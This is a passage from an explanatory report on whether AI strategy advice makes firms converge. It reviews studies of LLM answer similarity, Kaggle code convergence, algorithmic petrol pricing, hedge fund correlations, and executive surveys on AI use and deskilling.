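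The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations, according to *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026). IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* gives a higher figure, tens of thousands of queries. In many cases the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and cons.

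A fuller description of the company also had only a modest effect, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. The only figure for it, about 11%, comes from a marketing newsletter, AI Marketing Insights' *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*. If a model had recommended the distinctive product to 90 of 100 companies, a shift of that size would still leave it recommending that product to about 80.

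This is a weakness in an adviser, because the right choice depends on the firm. A chain with the lowest costs in the country has good reason to sell cheap standard food. But identical advice need not make firms alike when it is this general. Two chains that both try to be distinctive could do it in different ways, one with in-store bakeries and the other with fast delivery. Human advisers may not be very original either, since the researchers compare the models to a new MBA who repeats whatever is popular.

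The study is good evidence that several leading models lean the same way on strategy, but it cannot show how many boards follow them, because no company acted on the recommendations. Firms that get similar advice may still act differently. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, business owners got similar suggestions from GPT-4 and chose different ones to try. Managers also rarely ask an LLM only to pick one of two options, as the study did, and even then ChatGPT sometimes recommended both.

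### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of similarity between models. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social-media page about success and wealth, two versions of the Qwen model produced exactly the same one, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

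These scores look high partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different questions, which score only about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of answers that address the same question with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so they are still more alike than answers with different ideas, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

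Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original study had no human answers to compare with. Of the 750 metaphors for time that they collected from LLMs, 80.5% used a river, but people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared answers from 23 models with answers from people in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They gave the models 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages, and about three volunteers had also answered each request.

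| Pair of answers | Average or typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.11 |
| Same question, two people | 0.66 |
| Same question, two LLM answers with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same question, two different models | 0.75 |
| Same question, one model asked twice | 0.86 |

The first and third rows come from Schaeffer and colleagues, who used different questions, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little. The gap between models and people is harder to dismiss, because different models resembled one another more than people did in 12 of the 13 languages (the exception was Basque). The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', but when Davey and colleagues shortened the answers, repeated answers from one model were still much more alike than answers from different people.

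Newer AI models seem to give more repetitive answers than older ones, while the differences between models persist. Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that did. But answers from different models became more alike on the embedding score, which measures overall meaning. Many of the other measures cover things like headings and punctuation, which would matter little to a planning team.

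All these experiments gave every model the same request. Two firms rarely type the same words, and they have different information to add, so their answers should differ more than the answers in these experiments did.

### What people produce with AI

In an early experiment on the finished work of people who use AI, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some short-story writers get ideas from an LLM. Those writers' stories were individually more creative, but more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though readers got less variety overall. This conflict is much like the one in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model.

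It can be hard to tell whether stories have converged in ideas or in wording, but the two are easier to separate in computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs from 2019 to mid-2026 that people had submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors build models to predict the same data. He used one measure for the programs' literal text and another for their purpose and approach, and checked both on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles.

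One small detail shows how far a convention can spread. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Programmers had long liked 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used it. Before ChatGPT, the share was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards by about 1.2. (Burtch's text gives 0.92 for the later rate, but in his statistical model that is the increase in the rate.)

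The text of the rest of the code also became more similar. At the estimated trend, one measure of textual variety fell by about 14% in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The same measure, applied to variety in approach, did not fall. Most of the convergence was in routine matters such as variable names and loading data, and competitors' use of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

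Burtch's second measure, the average distance between programs in the same contest, is less conclusive. It shows no significant convergence in approach, but the margin of error includes a monthly decline as large as the decline in variety of text. Contests with more AI-written code had slightly less variety in approach (p = 0.028), although the difference was about half as large as for text. A small loss of variety in approach is therefore quite possible, but the text has clearly changed more.

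Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and leave others to the AI. Competitors tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not which random seed, so their algorithms stay varied while their seeds converge. If this is right, the effect on strategy depends on what planners ask. A grocery team that asks an LLM to write up its plan for bakery shops will get its own idea in familiar phrases. If the team instead asks which kind of shop to open, the model supplies the idea and may give the same one to a rival that asks.

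Kaggle also favours variety, because a competitor wins by beating everyone else on a clear score. Firms compete too, but a manager may be less likely to lose her job for copying the usual approach than for failing with an unusual one.

The Kaggle data also contain weak evidence of shared errors. During a contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses a hidden part. Scores dropped more from the visible part to the hidden part in contests where the programs were more alike. Competitors in those contests may all have tailored their work to the same visible data. This is only a correlation between contests, but it illustrates how the problems caused by similarity can go unnoticed until conditions change.

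Kaggle's organisers choose the problem, so its contests can't show whether AI narrows the range of problems that people take on. Scientists choose their own topics, and a topic can commit a laboratory for years, which makes the choice somewhat like a strategic decision. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who use AI gain influence while research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. A plausible reason is that AI is most useful where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to the same well-studied questions. Firms could similarly drift towards markets with good data, even if each uses a different AI system.

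### Prices that rise together

Some of the clearest evidence on competitors' real decisions comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied stations' profit margins after pricing software became widely available (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024). They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at those without. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software.

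Suppose two petrol stations in a small town each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, so each earns €400 a day. One station can win customers by cutting its price, until the other notices. Once both have software that can match a cut within minutes, neither gains much by cutting. If margins rise to 10 cents and drivers buy as much as before, each station earns €500 a day and the town's drivers pay €200 more a day in total.

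Neither owner has become better at predicting demand or choosing where to build, though both may reasonably call the extra profit a success, and a study that measured AI's value by profit would count it as one. The extra profit comes from drivers paying more, not from cheaper or better fuel, and it depends on the rival's behaviour. A new station with low prices or a competition regulator could end it.

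Petrol pricing is also very different from strategy. A station can reverse a price change in minutes, and the software usually sets the price itself, which goes beyond decision support. But the mechanism may matter outside petrol retail. *Beware the Agentic Convergence Trap* describes pricing and promotion tools in hotels, housing and grocery retail that led competitors to act alike without any agreement between them. It warns that such firms can lose what made them different and attract regulators.

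### Company accounts and investment funds

Xing and Chen (2025) looked for convergence in company strategy, using data from 2010 to 2023 on firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They found that firms that used AI had less distinctive strategies, partly because their product strategies and ways of thinking became more alike. This study addresses the question more directly than the tests of models do. But firms that tend to follow industry practice may be quicker both to adopt AI and to copy their rivals. The data also end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly concern older kinds of AI.

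The relationship may also depend on how heavily a firm relies on AI. *Striking the Balance* proposes that a moderate focus on AI makes a firm's strategy more distinctive, because the firm can build on its particular strengths, while a heavy focus makes it less distinctive.

Investment funds provide better data because their monthly returns show whether they have made similar bets. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that the returns of hedge funds driven by AI moved together less than those of other hedge funds. The average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for funds without AI, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). If every fund's returns were equally volatile, a pool of 100 AI funds would be about 18% as volatile as a single fund, and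 a pool of 100 funds without AI about 36% as volatile.

That result deserves some caution, because an earlier version of the paper, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (August 2025), reported greater similarity among AI funds. Since the conclusion reversed between drafts, it probably depends a good deal on how the researchers define and compare the funds. Even if the later version is right, it is weak evidence about firms that use the same AI, because AI funds made up only 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and have strong reasons to build their own systems and keep their methods secret. They also stopped outperforming other funds after 2017, so having different methods from one another did not protect their advantage.

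Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, studied a broader set of about 2,000 funds. They compared funds whose advisers say in official brochures that they use AI with funds whose advisers do not say this. From July 2019 to July 2026, the returns of the AI group moved together slightly less, if anything. During three market scares, in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, the AI group's sales overlapped more, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Chance could explain all of these differences. If they are real, they would fit with AI funds that usually differ but sell more of the same holdings in a scare, though the return figures include the scares and so don't isolate normal times.

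The measurements also depend heavily on the method. When Meng and Chen had a second LLM classify the same brochures, its results often differed from the first's on which advisers used AI. Their estimate of how much fund managers' holdings had converged between 2013 and 2025 was 228% with one benchmark and 28% with another. The brochures don't record which model an adviser uses or when the adviser started using it, so they cannot show whether two funds take advice from the same source.

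Investment funds can make similar trades without using LLMs. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) gives the example of August 2007, when funds that traded on statistical models held similar positions and sold them at the same time. It also cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 US investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Many of those tools are built on the same few LLMs, so ordinary investors may now be more exposed to shared advice than hedge funds are.

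Product launches would be good to study next, because companies commit money to them and anyone can see them. No published study seems to have compared how similar rivals' launches were before and after the rivals adopted the same AI.

### What restores variety

Using different models helps only partly. In Davey and colleagues' data, switching from one model to two different ones closed about half of the gap between a repeated model and different people (from 0.86 to 0.75, with people at 0.66). Mixing models may help less with errors, because in the forecasting research, LLMs from three companies tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

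Using different prompts takes less effort. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but that could be due to chance. Rewording helped less in Romasanta and colleagues' study, perhaps because a choice between two options leaves a model little room to be original. They suggest using LLMs to produce more options and letting people choose. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary advises analysing each option's risks and benefits separately if the model recommends a mixture.

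Private data should be the strongest remedy, because a rival cannot buy it. But context in the prompt changed the strategic advice so little that a firm may have to do more than paste in a company profile. It could train the model further on its own data, though a single report about an unusual success might have little influence. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a small LLM on odd metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. After one example, the model was still more likely to describe time as a river, and it took five to seven copies of the example to change this. A metaphor is a very simple test, however. Fortier and colleagues also found that the preference for common answers was already present before suppliers trained their models to follow instructions, so suppliers may not be able to remove it easily in later training.

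People can also protect variety by coming up with ideas themselves and using AI only for drafting. Burtch cites an experiment by Asirvatham and colleagues (2026) in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas. The grocery team could have each planner write down two or three options before anyone opens the tool, which would also preserve the disagreement that March's organisations learned from.

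The team could then give several popular LLMs only public information and ask what a chain like its own should do, to get a rough idea of the advice its rivals are getting. If the team's plan matches the answers, it may still be right, since the obvious town for a depot is sometimes the best one. But the team should work out whether the depot would still be profitable if a rival built one there too.

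## What managers report in surveys

Few of the experiments and field studies involved the people who set strategy at large companies. Surveys do reach those people, and they cover thousands of firms. But respondents are describing their own judgement or their firm's, and researchers can seldom check the answers.

### Firms that say they learn with AI

In spring 2024, the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 3,467 people in 136 countries. *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues) reports that organisations combining general organisational learning with learning from AI are 1.6 times as likely to manage uncertainty as organisations that do little of either.

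The researchers measured learning by asking how far respondents agreed with nine statements about their organisation. Five were about learning in general, such as whether the organisation learns from experiments, tolerates failed ones and records its lessons. Four were about AI, such as whether employees learn from AI solutions. The researchers measured the handling of uncertainty in much the same way, with statements such as "AI will allow us to manage uncertainty in our industry."

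| Respondents' scores for learning | Share of respondents | Agreed that AI will allow them to manage uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Low on both kinds | 59% | 53% |
| High on general learning only | 14% | 58% |
| High on learning with AI only | 12% | 76% |
| High on both kinds | 15% | 82% |

Respondents who agreed with that statement were making a prediction about AI, not reporting how their firm had coped with past events. Respondents also said whether they felt prepared for particular disruptions. For changes in regulation, 79% of those high on both kinds of learning felt prepared, compared with 48% of those low on both. Nobody checked whether the firms whose respondents felt prepared went on to cope better.

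Each respondent answered the questions about both learning and uncertainty, so general optimism alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose that learning has no effect on preparedness, and that half of respondents are cheerful about their employer and agree with any favourable statement 80% of the time, while the other half agree 40% of the time. Among people who agree with at least seven of the nine learning statements, 79% would say they are prepared for new regulation, compared with 48% of everyone else. These figures match the survey's exactly only by coincidence, and the survey grouped people differently, but optimism could account for much of the gap.

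The wording of the questions also seems to affect which kind of learning looks useful. Compared with people low on both kinds of learning, those high only on general learning were 5 points more likely to agree with the statement about AI and uncertainty, while those high only on learning with AI were 23 points more likely. People who have just agreed with several favourable statements about AI may be inclined to agree with another. But when the question was about losing the knowledge of departing employees, preparedness was 64% among people high only on general learning, compared with 39% among those low on both.

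Ransbotham and colleagues also conclude that exploratory and high-risk AI projects make firms better learners. Their evidence is that firms with high scores invest more in such projects. But those firms may already have been good learners with enough money to take risks. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations, so it is weak evidence that AI improved any firm's strategy.

### Executives who see skills eroding

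BCG published a much gloomier survey in June 2026. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports that half of 70 senior executives already saw deskilling in their organisations, and that more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. The executives thought judgement and decision making were most at risk. More than half cited slower development of junior staff, and 43% cited fewer constructive debates.

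With a sample of only 70 people, the true share of executives who see deskilling could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%, even if BCG had chosen them at random. BCG also sells advice on both AI and staffing, so it stands to gain from the promise of AI in its 2024 survey and the warning about deskilling in its 2026 survey. When BCG (2024) announced the earlier results, it called AI essential for dealing with uncertainty. This commercial interest doesn't make either finding false, but it is a reason to want evidence from a source that doesn't sell such advice.

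A bigger problem is that executives rarely see their staff work without AI. They read finished reports, which may be good because the analyst is good or because the software is. Goel and colleagues warn that senior employees can appear to perform well while losing depth of judgement. If so, some of the executives who saw no deskilling have probably missed it. Others may have read a few careless AI-written memos and concluded that the writers had lost a skill, when the writers had only stopped bothering to use it.

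The findings of the two BCG surveys can both be true. The hypothetical grocery team got better at working with its tool but worse at working without it, so its managers could truthfully have reported learning in one survey and deskilling in the other.

Other groups surveyed also worry about skills, but they disagree about which ones are in danger. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills*, reports on a survey of 510 managers responsible for staff and training at large companies, 52% of whom said AI was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. BCG's executives thought the skills most dependent on human relationships, such as empathy and leadership, were relatively safe. General Assembly, which published the survey of managers, is a training company, so it has a commercial interest too.

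### What staff say about their own thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked about particular pieces of work and collected 936 examples of how people had used AI. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

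The survey asked about specific examples, which is better than asking whether AI has made people lazy in general. But each participant reported both their own confidence and their own critical thinking, and the difficulty of the task could affect both. Someone who asks an AI to tidy up a routine email has good reason to trust it and little to think critically about. The survey also measured thinking during a task rather than unaided skill afterwards, and few of the tasks were strategic.

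In *Is AI making employees less able?*, Davison (2026) reports that 50% of employees said they relied too much on AI, and 39% felt that this was eroding their skills and making them less intelligent. They may be right, but employees who have read a lot about AI and deskilling may also report these effects because they expect them.

Executives and managers seem to trust AI more than other staff do. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 American office workers by Charter, a workplace research and media company. About 33% of executives and 35% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16% of staff without managerial duties. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the survey, suggests that AI is better at the quick summaries executives want than at the specific problems their staff have to solve.

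Peck points out that Charter did not measure whether executives follow the AI's advice on important decisions. Trusting AI more than oneself can also be sensible. In the start-up prediction tournament, most managers would have done better with Gemini's ranking than with their own. To find out whether the executives' trust is misplaced, researchers would need to know how often the executives and the AI are each right.

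### Surveys run with central banks

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these weaknesses. It draws on surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through panels run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of rare groups such as executives can attract impostors, who make up as much as 80% of respondents in research the paper cites.

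The executives reported far less change than those BCG surveyed. Although 69% of firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average; 28% did not use it at all, and 7% used it for more than five hours. Most have therefore had little opportunity to lose judgement through their own use of AI, though AI-assisted work from their staff could still affect them.

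In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives how AI had changed various outcomes at their firms in 2025. One outcome was decision making, which is the closest a large executive survey comes to covering strategy. Executives reported an average improvement in decision making of 1.6% at large firms and about 2% at small ones, and both groups expected more than 3% in 2026.

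A 2% improvement in decision making is hard to interpret because the questionnaire, printed in Baslandze and colleagues' *Internet Appendix* (2026), asked about "decision-making speed or accuracy" as a single item. A board that used to take six weeks over an acquisition and now takes two could report a large improvement even if it chose worse targets.

The finance executives also rated how helpful AI was for 18 kinds of work, from 0 for not helpful to 2 for very helpful. Mergers and acquisitions, the most clearly strategic task on the list, scored lowest, at 0.45. Marketing and product development scored highest, at 0.95, and financial planning and decision making scored 0.88. AI may be less helpful for mergers, or the executives may not have tried it much on them.

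Executives' answers about productivity aren't quite consistent. On average they said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is probably due to a delay, because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the gain implied by their expectations for 2026. But those expectations come from the same executives, so enthusiasm for AI could have raised both figures. Data on actual revenue would test the explanation better.

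Firms that invested in AI mainly to improve decision making and management did not report larger implied productivity gains than other firms. Larger gains were associated with investing in AI to develop products and reach customers. This is a little discouraging for AI decision support, although a better strategic decision in 2025 would probably not have raised revenue by the end of that year.

### Why the answers can be wrong

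People often misjudge their own skill, and AI makes this easier because they mostly see their assisted work. In the month-long misinformation study, some participants felt that the AI was teaching them, but average scores without it fell. People can also underestimate their skill. A planner who feels slow and clumsy on her first day without AI may need only a few hours to return to her old standard, but if she answers a survey that morning, she will report that she has lost her skill.

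The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt AI and 300 of them make better decisions as a result. If 40% of those 300 firms answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, 120 of the 260 replies will come from firms that improved. Researchers will find that 46% of adopters improved, when the true figure is 30%. About 24% of the panel that Baslandze and colleagues drew on replied, or 45% of those who had been active recently, so this kind of error is possible. A survey about deskilling could instead overstate the harm, because worried executives may be keener to take part. Charter surveyed only people who already used AI at work, which leaves out anyone who tried it and gave up.

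Even an honest and typical respondent has to guess what would have happened without AI. Suppose the grocery chain buys an AI system in the same year that a rival goes bankrupt, and the chain's sales per worker rise by 4%. The finance director knows the 4% figure exactly, but she can't tell from her accounts how much of the rise is due to AI. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives they surveyed forecast their own firms' sales and employment well. This is good evidence that the executives know their businesses, but much weaker evidence that they can separate the effect of AI from everything else.

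Executives can also blame AI for harm it didn't cause. One of BCG's executives said there was less discussion "because everything needs to be done immediately", but impatient managers can cause that without AI. Remote work and cuts to training budgets could also slow the development of junior staff.

Answers also depend on who is asked. American executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%, so at least one group must be quite wrong.

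### What surveys are good for

Managers are more reliable when they report facts they can look up or remember easily, such as which tools their firm pays for and whether it has a policy on AI. In the four-country survey, the most common use of AI was generating text with LLMs (41% of firms), followed by processing data with machine learning and creating visual content (around 30% each).

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because of differences in timing, wording and who responds. Asking the same kind of people the same question each time removes some of these differences. In Britain, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Software records give more detail about what people do with a tool. *How Organizations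 Use AI* (2026) uses records from the business version of ChatGPT to compare different kinds of workers six months after their firms adopted it. But such records don't cover any AI that staff use elsewhere.

Surveys could also establish how many firms ever test their staff without AI, but the large surveys described here don't seem to have included that question. BCG asked executives a related one, and only one in ten said their company had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling, while a third said their company had never explicitly discussed it. Goel and colleagues describe some exceptions. An Indian bank holds a session without AI on the first Friday of every month, and Shell has junior staff produce their own baseline analysis before they use AI to refine it. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that David Martin of BCG recommends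 a week without AI every quarter. These exercises give staff practice, but a firm would learn more if it also scored the work and kept the scores.

The central-bank panels may already provide the basis for a better study than one that relies on executives' opinions of their own foresight. They collect executives' forecasts of their firms' sales a year ahead, compare them with actual sales, and now record how many hours the executives use AI. Researchers could check whether executives' forecasts became more accurate after they took up AI, compared with their own earlier forecasts and with those of executives who hardly use it. Forecasting their own firms' sales is only a small part of strategy, though. Executives might also consult AI while filling in the survey, so the study would at best measure how well they forecast with its help.
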